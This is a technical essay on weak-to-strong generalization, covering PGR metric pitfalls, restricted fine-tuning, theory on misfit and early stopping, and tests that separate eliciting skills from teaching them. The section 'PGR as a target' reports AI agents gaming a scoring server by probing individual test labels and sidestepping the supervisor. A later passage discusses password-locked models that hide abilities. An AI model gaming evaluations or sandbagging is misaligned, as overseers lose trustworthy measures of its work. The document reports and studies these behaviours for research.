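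A well-trained ceiling can still be too low, because the supervisor may know things that the student doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Students also got some questions right that the large model trained on correct labels got wrong. The paper attributes these gains to knowledge from the supervisor, and estimates that a student making full use of this knowledge would do significantly better than the usual ceiling.

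This slightly complicates the elicitation premise. If the supervisor contributes knowledge of its own, a restriction might block useful information along with the errors. PGR measured against the usual ceiling would not show this loss, since a student could reach 100% without using that information.

### The untrained model

PGR compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, but not with the same model before training. A student can therefore recover much of the gap and still perform worse than it did before training.

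Burns and colleagues found this with chess puzzles. The task was to give the best move in a position, and the models had seen many games during pretraining. The students trained on 50,000 puzzles labelled by a smaller model. Almost all of them beat their supervisors, so their PGRs were positive. But some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model zero-shot (with no training on puzzles).

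Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the student 40% and the ceiling 60%. PGR is then 50%, which looks respectable. But if the student model solved 45% before training on the weak labels, that training lowered its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Comparing the student with the untrained model is especially important for restricted training, because the most extreme restriction is not to train the model at all. If the untrained model beats the fully trained student, a penalty or a small adapter may improve the result merely by keeping the student closer to the untrained model. The restricted student would then be better than the fully trained one, but that would not be a reason to use the weak labels.

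The untrained model can also look worse than it is if it has only one attempt. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions to small programming puzzles, which a program could check exactly. The trained model solved more puzzles than the untrained one when each had 8 attempts per puzzle, but fewer when each had 64. This happened in all four training runs, although four is a small number. A fair comparison should therefore give the untrained model a good prompt and report results for more than one number of attempts if the task allows it.

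Strozzi also uses a score called "headroom closed", which divides the improvement by the distance from the starting score to 100%. It needs no trained ceiling, so it avoids the problem of undertrained ceilings, and it takes the untrained model into account. It makes less sense for tasks where 100% is out of reach, such as predicting preferences that people disagree on.

### The hardest questions

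An average can also hide a loss on the questions people want a strong model for. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. Puzzles that people find harder have higher Elo ratings. The cutoff for the easy puzzles varied between 800 and 1,300, and the hard test puzzles were rated at least 2,000.

Averaged over all test puzzles, the trained models beat the untrained ones. The improvement extended to puzzles much harder than those used in training, often to ratings of 1,500 or more. On the hard puzzles, however, the trained models did no better than the untrained ones, or did slightly worse.

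There were no wrong labels in this experiment, so weak supervision in the usual sense can't explain the result. The experiment is closer to a case where people label only the problems they can solve. A good average PGR would then be weak evidence of how well the model does on the problems they can't solve. Restricting training might help on the hard puzzles by preserving the skill the model had before training, but this experiment did not test that.

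### Comparing students by points

It therefore helps to report differences in percentage points. Le and colleagues use three such measures. The first is how much the student beats its supervisor on the training dataset, and the second is how much it beats its supervisor on a new dataset. The third is the second minus any amount by which the student fell below its supervisor on the training dataset. For instance, one Llama student beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on the new dataset but fell 15.67 points below it on the training dataset, so its third score is −5.72.

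These measures still work when the gap is tiny, but they don't show how much room for improvement remains. A gain of 5 points is excellent if the ceiling is 6 points above the supervisor but poor if the ceiling is 30 points above. Le and colleagues therefore also report the distance to a ceiling, which they split into two parts.

Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for changes in the activations of the model's last layer, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. They trained each student on one dataset and tested it on the others of the same type. The ceiling for each test was a large model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. The shortfall then splits as follows:

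total shortfall = (new-dataset ceiling − original-dataset ceiling) + (original-dataset ceiling − student)

All three models are tested on the new dataset. The "original-dataset ceiling" is a large model trained on correct labels from the student's training dataset. The first bracket is therefore the loss from moving to unfamiliar data, and the second is the additional loss from weak labels. The table gives averages in percentage points. The familiar-data averages cover 12 combinations of model family and dataset, and the new-data averages cover 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and test dataset.

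| Training method | Shortfall on familiar data | Shortfall on new data | Part due to the new data | Part added by weak labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Extra reward for confident answers | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM (the strong model writes reasons, the weak one labels) | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

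On familiar data, the average ANCHOR student scores slightly above its ceiling, so it seems to have nothing left to recover. On new data, it falls 5.45 points short. Weak supervision accounts for only 0.23 points of that shortfall, so even perfect labels for the original dataset would hardly help.

Part of the 5.22 points may not be lost capability. The datasets come from different annotators with different instructions, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. A model can fail to predict a new group's preferences just because it learned what another group wanted. The ceilings are also rank-16 LoRAs, so none of these figures includes any loss from using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

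The average of 0.23 also hides large differences in both directions. The ANCHOR student beat the original-dataset ceiling in 11 of the 24 combinations, once by 5.2 points, and fell 4.8 points short in another. The result is decent evidence that weak labels added little on average in this set-up, but a developer can't use it to predict what will happen on any one new task.

### Better supervisors and a few correct labels

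PGR can fall even when the supervisor and the student both improve. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and the student's from 74% to 77%, while the ceiling stays at 82%. PGR drops from 64% to 58%, because the supervisor now accounts for more of the student's accuracy. Conversely, replacing the supervisor with a worse one raises PGR if the student's accuracy doesn't change.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, found this effect in theory and in experiments on estimating people's ages from photographs. As they trained the supervisor on more correct labels, PGR tended to fall. In their theory, the errors caused by noisy labels shrink for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

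They also suggest a comparison that PGR omits. The supervisor has to learn from some correct labels, and a developer could train the strong model directly on those instead. Their "outperforming ratio" is the squared error of this directly trained model divided by the student's. If the ratio is below 1, the directly trained model has the lower error, and using the weak supervisor is wasted effort.

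Their formulas show that this can happen even when PGR looks fine. Suppose the supervisor uses 200 features and the strong model 100, with an overlap of 90, and that there are 1,000 correct labels and 10,000 weak ones. If random noise in the correct labels is the only source of error, the squared errors, as multiples of the noise variance, are:

- 0.200 for the supervisor
- 0.114 for the student
- 0.100 for the strong model trained on the 1,000 correct labels
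- 0.009 for the ceiling

The student's PGR, calculated from errors instead of accuracies, is 45%, but its outperforming ratio is 0.88, so direct training on the correct labels would have worked better. If the overlap were only 10 features, the student's error would be about 0.015 and weak supervision would be well worth using.

This comparison isn't always possible. In the standard experiment, the supervisor stands in for a person, and the correct labels it was trained on serve only to create that stand-in. Nobody would have such labels for a task that people can't judge. But developers often have correct labels for an easier version of the task, and a strong model trained on those is a useful baseline.

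### PGR as a target

Researchers still use PGR widely. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it the same way as the 2023 experiments. AI systems have also been given PGR to maximise. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, Claude agents raised it from 0.23 to 0.97.

That experiment avoided several of the faults above. Wen and colleagues chose two models with a large gap between them, and their test set included examples unlike the training data. The agents couldn't see the correct labels and submitted their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. But they could submit as often as they liked, so the test set effectively became part of development.

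The agents exploited this in several ways. Some tried many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next one. For example, if the scores of equally good models have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 100 will score about 2.5 points above average. With a 15-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, that adds about 17 percentage points to PGR without making any model better.

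Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one answer, resubmitting and seeing whether PGR went up. One agent working on mathematics ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem, and one working on coding ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that a submission limit stopped such tricks only when it was very low, around 10 over hundreds of hours of work.

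These tricks would work with plain accuracy too, so they aren't specific to PGR. But some of the agents' legitimate methods would probably also help a model trained on correct labels, and that problem is more specific to PGR. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, combined 16 training runs and averaged each prediction over both orders of the two answers. A ceiling measured without these extras is too low, just as the old ceiling would have been too low for generative fine-tuning.

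The best evidence that the gains were real is that the top method also worked on mathematics and, less well, on coding. The second method tested made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. That result is hard to compare with the original one, because a 0.5-point gain would be a PGR of 0.5 if the gap were 1 point and 0.025 if it were 20 points.

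### What to report

A study of restricted training should give the following accuracies, all on the same test questions:

- the weak supervisor
- the student, both with the restriction and with full fine-tuning on the same weak labels
- the restricted ceiling and the full ceiling, each with its own tuned settings
- the untrained model with a good prompt
- all of these again on the hardest questions

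Readers can calculate either PGR from these figures and see the capacity loss and the supervision loss in points. If they also had the test set's size and the variation between runs, they could judge which differences are large enough to matter.

Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on human attempts, but most datasets don't, so finding their hardest questions requires another method. Burns and colleagues tried rating each question by the smallest model that reliably answers it after training on correct labels. They also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was harder. GPT-4's ratings agreed with other measures of difficulty better on competition mathematics than on some language tasks, where there was little agreement. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for small models.

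Burns and colleagues came fairly close to meeting this standard in 2023. One of their charts shows the average accuracy of heads and of fully fine-tuned models, trained either on weak labels or on correct ones. The untrained models appear in a separate comparison on seven tasks. Neither comparison reports results for the hardest questions separately.

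## When does restriction save more than it costs?

A restriction improves the student only if it prevents more damage from wrong labels than it causes in lost capability. In the most direct tests, Burns and colleagues found no significant benefit from adapters or from penalties on the weights. Stopping training early helped, but finding the best stopping point required correct labels. In theory, a restriction works when the student can easily express the truth but not the supervisor's errors. Without correct labels, it is hard to tell whether that holds for a given task.

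### The break-even condition

The fully trained student ends up below the full ceiling by its supervision loss. The restricted student ends up below the same ceiling by its own supervision loss plus the capacity loss. The restricted student is therefore better exactly when

supervision loss with full fine-tuning − supervision loss with the restriction > capacity loss

Unless the restricted student beats its own ceiling, restriction can't save more than the supervision loss with full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning loses 8 points to wrong labels, a head that loses 10 points of capability can't produce a net gain, however well it filters out errors. An adapter that loses 1 point only has to prevent a little more than 1 of those 8 points. The tightest restrictions may filter out the most errors, but they also lose the most capability.

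The capacity loss can also be negative, as it was for the heads that Kumar and colleagues tested on unfamiliar kinds of images. In that case, a restriction can be worthwhile even if it prevents no copying.

For linear heads under squared error, the condition has a more specific form. In the formula from Li and Cai, the student's squared error is the part of the truth that the head can't express plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can. Suppose a developer narrows the head so that it can no longer use some directions in the activations. Applying the formula before and after gives

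change in squared error = truth in the removed directions − supervisor's error in the removed directions

where both terms are mean squares. Narrowing the head helps when the weak labels contain more error than truth in the directions it removes. The supervisor's errors elsewhere don't matter, because the student learns them either way.

### What happened in direct tests

Burns and colleagues got no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or dropout, or from LoRA at any rank they tried. Averaging the weights over the course of training didn't help either, nor did training a head first and then the whole network, although that method worked well for Kumar and colleagues.

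Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students match the original weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate. Making a student copy less is not enough to improve its accuracy, since most of what it copies is correct.

The null result for LoRA is probably the most informative. A well-tuned adapter usually loses little capacity on tasks like these, so if the student did no better than with full fine-tuning, the adapter probably didn't reduce the supervision loss much either. The result for strong weight decay is harder to interpret, because a reduction in copying could have offset a loss of capability. Burns and colleagues don't report how well these restricted students perform when trained on correct labels, which would separate the two effects. The tests were also preliminary, so they are decent evidence that restriction doesn't easily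 help, but they only weakly support the claim that it can't.

Stopping early did better. Ideal stopping added 15 percentage points of PGR on the text tasks, or about 3 points of accuracy if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 22 points. A developer without correct labels could stop when the student agrees best with held-out weak labels, but that method fell about 10 points of PGR short of the ideal and so gained only about a third of the benefit. This is probably because a student that learns its supervisor's predictable errors also agrees with the supervisor more often on new examples.

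On the chat-preference task, even ideal stopping added only about 5 points of PGR. All these gains are slightly overstated, because the best of many noisy test scores tends to be high partly by luck.

A restriction also has to compete with methods that reduce copying without limiting what the student can learn. The most successful one in the 2023 experiments was an extra reward for confident answers. The student minimises

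(1 − α) × misfit to the weak labels + α × misfit to its own answers, rounded to yes or no

and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Every weight can still change, but the student has less reason to give up a confident answer when the supervisor disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and a similar reward didn't help on familiar data in the reward-model experiments by Le and colleagues.

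Improving the labels is another option. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that strong students overfitted to wrong weak labels in mathematics. Discarding those labels can leave a poorer set of questions, which makes the student generalise badly to hard ones. Their method improves both the labels and the questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% on some models. None of these alternatives reduces capacity in the way that freezing weights does.

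### Why low rank may not prevent copying

Changing the LoRA rank probably made no difference because even a rank-1 adapter has far more capacity than it takes to memorize the label errors. If 30% of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, recording which ones takes about 8,800 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model can probably store millions.

This explanation is an inference that Burns and colleagues didn't test. They used probabilities as weak labels, which can carry more than 1 bit each, and they don't give the sizes of their models. But even at 10 bits per label, 10,000 labels would carry only 100,000 bits.

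Fully fine-tuned students have far more capacity than they need to memorize every weak label, yet they still outperform their supervisors. A student that can learn its supervisor's errors therefore won't necessarily do so. The kind of error and the order in which the student learns things seem to matter more than the number of trainable weights.

### Which errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues tested this with heads trained on a mid-sized model's frozen activations for a set of science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor, but did much better when the same number of labels were wrong at random. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the supervisor's errors.

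A third version combined systematic and random errors. The supervisor used 300 features, and Burns and colleagues then flipped some of its labels at random. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips.

In all these tests, every layer of the student network was frozen, which is about as restricted as a trained student can be. Freezing therefore gives little protection against errors that the frozen features can express. It also isn't needed against random errors, at least when there are enough labels to average them out.

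With full fine-tuning, too, PGR depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Burns and colleagues made several equally accurate sets of labels, for example by flipping the labels of the longest questions or of those the ceiling model found hardest. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's ordinary mistakes.

In the most extreme test, every question included the supervisor's answer, and average PGR fell to 0.002. The extra reward for confident answers raised it only to 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Restricting how much the student could change would probably not have helped either, because copying the supervisor only requires finding one word in the prompt and repeating it, which a pretrained model can already do. Learning to judge the question might well take a larger change.

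This makes it hard to predict how restriction would work with human supervisors. A language model may copy their errors more readily than a small model's, so restriction would have more copying to prevent. But if the model already represents the human errors well, it could copy them with only a small change, which a restriction would allow.

### Gain and misfit

For heads on frozen features, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simple guarantee. They define the misfit as the mean squared difference between the trained student's answers and the weak labels. Then

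student's squared error ≤ supervisor's squared error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 2. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Of the functions the head can express, training finds the one closest to the weak labels. If the head can also express the true function, the lines from the student to the labels and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

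The guarantee assumes that weak labels are unlimited and that the head can express the truth exactly, which rules out any capacity loss from the restriction. All the guaranteed improvement comes from the restriction, because a student that could match every weak label would have no misfit and so no guaranteed gain.

Charikar and colleagues also consider a head that can get no closer to the truth than a squared distance of ε. The guarantee then weakens in proportion to √ε, and weakens further when data is limited. Since √0.01 is 0.1, even a small capacity loss could remove most of a modest guaranteed gain.

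The misfit can mislead badly when the assumption fails. If the supervisor is perfect but the head can't express the truth, the misfit equals the capacity loss, and the student is worse than its supervisor by that amount. Tightening a restriction never lowers the misfit, so a large misfit can mean that the student has filtered out errors or that it has lost part of the truth.

Later work extends the guarantee to classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for heads trained with a reversed KL loss, which puts more weight on the supervisor's confident answers. This proof again assumes that the frozen features can express the truth.

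### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

Li and Cai give an example in which the same restriction helps or hurts depending on something that can't be determined from unlabelled data. Let u, z and v be independent features that are each +1 or −1 at random. The supervisor outputs 2u + z + v. The student's head can express u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z.

| If the truth is | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
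| --- | --- | --- |
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Dropping v hurts in the top row, where the supervisor is right about v, and helps in the bottom row, where the supervisor is wrong about it. The inputs, weak labels and trained student are the same in both rows. An unrestricted student with unlimited weak labels would match the supervisor, so the table also shows whether the restriction beats full training in this example.

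A developer is missing only one number. With q standing for the part of the weak label that the student didn't learn (here v),

supervisor's error − student's error = mean square of weak labels − mean square of student's answers − 2 × average of (correct answer × q)

Only the last term needs correct labels, and it is an ordinary average. In this example, 100 correct labels would usually be enough to estimate the difference to within about 0.2, which would distinguish a gain of 3 from a loss of 1. A developer with a few hundred correct labels could use them to score both a restricted student and a fully trained one. This isn't possible for tasks that nobody can label correctly, and results on easier tasks may not carry over to them.

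### Why stopping early can work

A student that could copy its supervisor perfectly can still outperform it if training stops early enough. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and frozen in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. The student has far more hidden units than the supervisor and an unlimited supply of weak labels. The supervisor fits the correct answers as well as its few units allow.

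After training for time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of what the weak labels contain in each direction. The rate λ is high in directions where the student's features vary a lot. The table shows an invented case with a leading direction (λ = 1) and a minor one (λ = 0.01). The correct values are 1 in the leading direction and 0 in the minor one. The supervisor's answers are 0.9 and 0.3, so its squared error is 0.100.

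| Training time | Leading part learned | Minor part learned | Student's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.011 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.024 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 5, the student has learned nearly everything in the leading direction and almost none of the supervisor's error in the minor one. By time 500, it copies the supervisor almost exactly. Medvedev and colleagues also found in their simulations that long training removed the student's advantage.

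The theory assumes that the truth lies entirely in the leading directions. If the supervisor's 0.3 in the minor direction were correct, stopping at time 5 would leave a squared error of 0.093, compared with 0.010 at time 500. Rare patterns tend to lie in minor directions, so early stopping risks leaving them unlearned, much as weight decay does.

Even ideal stopping has a limit. If the truth has a mean square of 1 and the supervisor's squared error is L, then

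student's squared error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

Medvedev and colleagues prove a limit on how much a student can improve on its supervisor when both are networks with random features. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could in principle produce a student with an error of about 0.009. If the supervisor's error is 0.5, the student's is at least 0.19, and if it is 0.9, the student's is at least 0.65. A supervisor that has learned very little therefore can't produce a good student in this setting. Using a chain of students, each supervising the next, relaxes the limit but doesn't remove it. Pretrained models may not have the same limit.

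Early stopping can matter less when data is limited. In the networks that Oh and colleagues analyse, a student trained on a finite set of weak labels can beat its supervisor without stopping early.

### When a penalty on the student helps

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that, in ridge regression, whether penalizing the student helps depends on how heavily the supervisor was penalized. Suppose the supervisor learns 500 weights from 2,000 correct but noisy labels, and the noise is as strong as the signal. The best ridge penalty for the supervisor is 500/2,000, or 0.25. If its penalty was smaller than that, a student with a suitable penalty can outperform it. Otherwise, no student penalty helps.

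A penalty on the student shrinks the supervisor's weights a second time. Some further shrinkage is useful when the supervisor's own penalty was too small, because its weights still contain too much noise. If the supervisor was trained with the best penalty, its weights have already been shrunk as much as its data justify, and shrinking them more mostly removes signal.

The result also depends on how many weak labels the student has relative to its number of weights. If it has more labels than weights, any sufficiently small penalty lets it outperform an under-penalised supervisor. If it has fewer, the penalty has to fall within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

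These results assume that both models use the same features, that those features can express the truth exactly and that the penalty treats every direction alike. If the features couldn't fully express the truth, the student would have an additional capacity loss that its penalty couldn't remove. If pretraining has given the student features that point towards the truth, the penalty restricts the right direction less, and the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best penalty. In simulations, this happened when the student's features were closely aligned with the truth, but not when they were poorly aligned.

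*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) also finds that the penalty is essential. With a suitable penalty, the student can have a better scaling law than its teacher, meaning its error falls faster as training scales up. That doesn't happen in linear regression without a penalty.

### Errors the student already has room for

Copying the training labels exactly isn't always harmful. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, divide a model's features into a principal part, which varies consistently across examples, and a remainder that behaves like noise. A student can use the remainder to memorise individual labels with almost no effect on its answers to new questions. The only label errors that carry over to those answers are the ones the student can express through the principal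 part.

In their simplest example, the correct answer y varies with variance 1. The supervisor's input is a noisy version of y, and after training its predictions are about 0.6y + 0.49ζ, where ζ is unrelated noise. Its squared error is 0.4² + 0.49², or 0.40. The student's principal feature is y itself. The student matches the weak labels almost perfectly on the training data, but on new data it predicts 0.6y, because its principal feature does not predict ζ. Its squared error is therefore 0.4², or 0.16.

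The memorising does no harm here, so a penalty strong enough to stop it would not help. It could also increase the remaining error. That error comes from the supervisor's answers being too small, and a penalty on the student would shrink the student's answers further.

More generally, Xue and colleagues show that wrong labels make the student lose roughly what it can learn through its principal features but the supervisor can't learn through its own. This partly supports the idea behind restriction, because narrowing the student's principal features would leave it less able to learn the supervisor's errors. However, it would also leave the student less able to learn the truth.

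They turned this overlap into a measure that needs no labels. In experiments with 150 small models of molecules and 52 language models, including 28 that supervised a fully fine-tuned Qwen-7B, the measure correlated strongly with the student's actual error. This doesn't contradict Li and Cai, because the measure ranks different supervisors for the same student and relies on assumptions about the features. It estimates only the supervision loss, not the error that remains even with correct labels when the truth lies partly outside the student's principal features.

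Most of these analyses treat training as fitting a linear function to fixed features, but *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also considers a small network whose features change. The task combines an easy skill specific to it, such as the vocabulary of a new language, with a hard skill that many tasks share, such as logical reasoning. The supervisor learns only the easy skill, while the student already has the hard one from pretraining. After a single training step on the weak labels, the student has learned the easy skill and kept the hard one, but much longer training could make it forget the hard one. Stopping early helps here because pretraining has already supplied the hard skill. The student couldn't have learned that skill from these labels under any restriction, because the supervisor never learned it.

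## What separates eliciting knowledge from adding computation?

Elicitation makes a model use a procedure it can already carry out, whereas adding computation gives it a new one. No existing test reliably separates the two. Heads and prompts mostly elicit, but even a rank-1 adapter has taught a small model a new procedure. None of these methods adds layers to a network, but some can make a language model write out more steps, which allows longer computations than a single pass.

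### Four reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose a user types "25 × 34 =" and wants the answer in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and each place is worth seven times the one to its right. In ordinary notation the two numbers are 19 and 25. Their product is 475, which is 1246 in base 7. A model might answer 850, the base-10 product, for any of these reasons:

- Readable answer. The model works out 1246 internally but outputs 850 anyway. A linear head trained on its activations could recover the right digits.
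- Unused skill. The model can multiply in base 7 but assumes base 10. Its activations don't contain 1246, because it never ran the base-7 procedure. Adding "in base 7" to the prompt is enough.
- New combination. The model can convert numbers between bases and can multiply in base 10, but it never puts these steps together, even when the prompt asks for a base-7 product.
- No existing parts. The model can't convert between bases, multiply digits or carry.

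A procedure counts as new computation if the starting model doesn't carry it out under any ordinary prompt or in many samples. This includes both new combinations of existing parts and procedures with no existing parts. The difference between the two is a matter of degree, since any model that can copy and compare digits has some of the parts of arithmetic, and a current language model has nearly all of them.

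### Probes and repeated sampling

The natural test for a readable answer is to train a linear head on the activations and see whether it gets new problems right. If the head fails, the activations may still contain the answer in a form that no linear head can read, as in the XOR example, or the prompt may not have made the model compute the answer.

A probe's success can also be misleading, because the probe may have learned to do the task itself. The last digit of a base-7 product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so there are just 49 cases. A small neural network could learn all of them from activations that encode the question but not the answer.

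One control is to train the same probe on a randomly initialised model, which has no skills to find. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) did this with GPT-2, using a trained prefix as the probe. The prefix did better than the other probes on the pretrained model but worse than them on the random model, where it barely beat always guessing the most common label. That was still well above chance, so the prefix had apparently learned from the training data which label was most common.

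Repeated sampling tests whether a model ever gives the right answer, but a model can reach that answer by lucky guessing. Base 7 has 2,058 four-digit numbers, and 2,058 random guesses would include any particular one, such as 1246, at least once about 63% of the time. The test is useless for yes-or-no questions because a few random guesses will usually include the right answer.

A model can also have a skill and never show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Sampling without the password could miss such an ability completely. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared ways of bringing out hidden abilities like these and found that fine-tuning worked best. Giving examples in the prompt and writing the start of the model's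 answer worked fairly well, but steering its activations didn't. Deliberately hidden skills may be harder to elicit than ones a model simply doesn't use, so this is a rather severe test.

Sampling is an especially weak test for long procedures. Suppose a model gets each step of a 2,000-step calculation right 99% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. It would succeed about twice in a billion attempts, so in practice nobody would see a success. If training raised its accuracy per step to 99.9%, it would succeed 13.5% of the time. The improvement would look like a new skill, although the model could already do every step fairly well.

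### Counting examples and parameters

If a model already has a skill, it should need very little training to show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. They define the loss on an answer as −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, so an answer with a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits. Excess description length, or EDL, is then

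EDL = total loss on n training answers, each measured just before the model trains on it − n × final loss on new examples

EDL measures how much the model learned from the training data that also helps it answer new questions. If the labels are random, EDL is about zero, no matter how thoroughly the model memorises them.

Suppose a model can multiply in every base from 7 to 16 and assigns them equal probability. If its first training example is 25 × 34 = 1246, it gives that answer a probability of one in ten, so its loss is 3.3 bits. The equation is true only in base 7, so an ideal learner would need no further examples to identify the base. Its EDL would stay at 3.3 bits even if it trained on thousands more.

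A model that has to learn the products of base-7 digits needs many more examples. If each example covers one of the 49 digit pairs at random and the model learns nothing from it about the other pairs, the model needs about 219 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues predict that EDL per example in such cases rises as training approaches full coverage and then falls. Elicitation should not show that rise.

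*Bits That Count* (2026) tested the measure on several model families, on tasks including arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information with elicitation than with teaching, and in many cases a single example brought out much of what the model could do. Controlled experiments also linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

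EDL is probably the best of these tests, but it can still mislead. A model that can already multiply in base 7 may have to learn to start with "The answer is", and the bits used to learn that phrase look like learning a skill unless researchers score only the digits. The result also depends on the learning rate and other training settings. A rule that applies to 1% of questions contributes very little to EDL, even if the model needs a new procedure to follow it.

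Another approach is to count trained parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a random selection of each model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across tasks, model sizes and model families.

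These numbers are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might need fewer. They make elicitation the likely explanation but don't prove it. A table of all 49 base-7 digit products takes at most about 275 bits, which would fit into fewer than 140 parameters at 2 bits each. Storing a table is much easier than getting a model to use it, but a new procedure can evidently be short enough to fit into a tiny update. An update that recovers 95% of an average gap could also still fail on exactly the questions that need new computation.

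*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a random fraction of a model's weights, usually for 100 steps, and divides the resulting score by the score from training all of them. It then compares this ratio with that of control models of similar size, which avoids having to decide how few weights count as few. If the suspect model needs fewer weights than the controls do, it probably had the behaviour already. However, the controls must lack the behaviour, and researchers can't be sure that they do.

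The size of the weight change is less informative, because weights can change a lot without the model learning anything. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same.

Small weight changes are also hard to interpret. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that small random changes to the weights of a large, well-pretrained model often make it better at a particular task, while such improvements are very rare for small or poorly trained models. This fits the elicitation premise, but it also means that a large model may need only a small weight change to gain a new combination of skills, just as it does to start using one it already has but doesn't use.

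### What prompts can and can't teach

Researchers have also proved results about what each kind of restriction allows. The best known concern prefix-tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the input at every layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt placed before the question can't do anything that a prefix can't.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, start from how attention works. For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on. A prefix takes a share a of that total, which leaves

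new weight on a token = old weight × (1 − a)

If the head used to give one digit 60% of its attention and another 40%, and the prefix takes half, the digits get 30% and 20%. The ratio between them is still 3 to 2. With a single prefix vector, the output of the layer becomes

(1 − a) × original output + a × a fixed vector

so the prefix can push the output in one direction but can't make the layer compare the digits differently. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that set the attention.

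Petrov and colleagues then trained small transformers on simple tasks with sequences of digits and tried to teach them further tasks with a prefix:

| Tasks in pretraining | Target task | Accuracy with a trained prefix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% |
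| The same four | Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |

The prefix brought out unused skills easily and even produced a new combination, but it failed when the task needed something the model had never done. Full fine-tuning reached 85% on descending sorting. On the counting task, a rank-1 LoRA reached 92% in a four-layer model, while a prefix with exactly as many trainable numbers got 0%. The prefix therefore didn't fail for lack of parameters. This is also good evidence that a tiny adapter can teach a procedure the model didn't have, at least when the procedure is simple. (Counting needs only two layers.)

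The limit on attention is weaker in deep models. A prefix changes the output of one layer, which is the input to the next, so it can change the next layer's attention. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, trained prefixes for Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-3B and found that the last layer's relative attention over the real tokens changed noticeably, although they plotted only one example from each of two datasets. They also compared activations in Qwen's 18th layer before and after training, using a similarity score that is 1 when nothing has changed. The score was 0.998 for LoRA and 0.824 for prefix-tuning.

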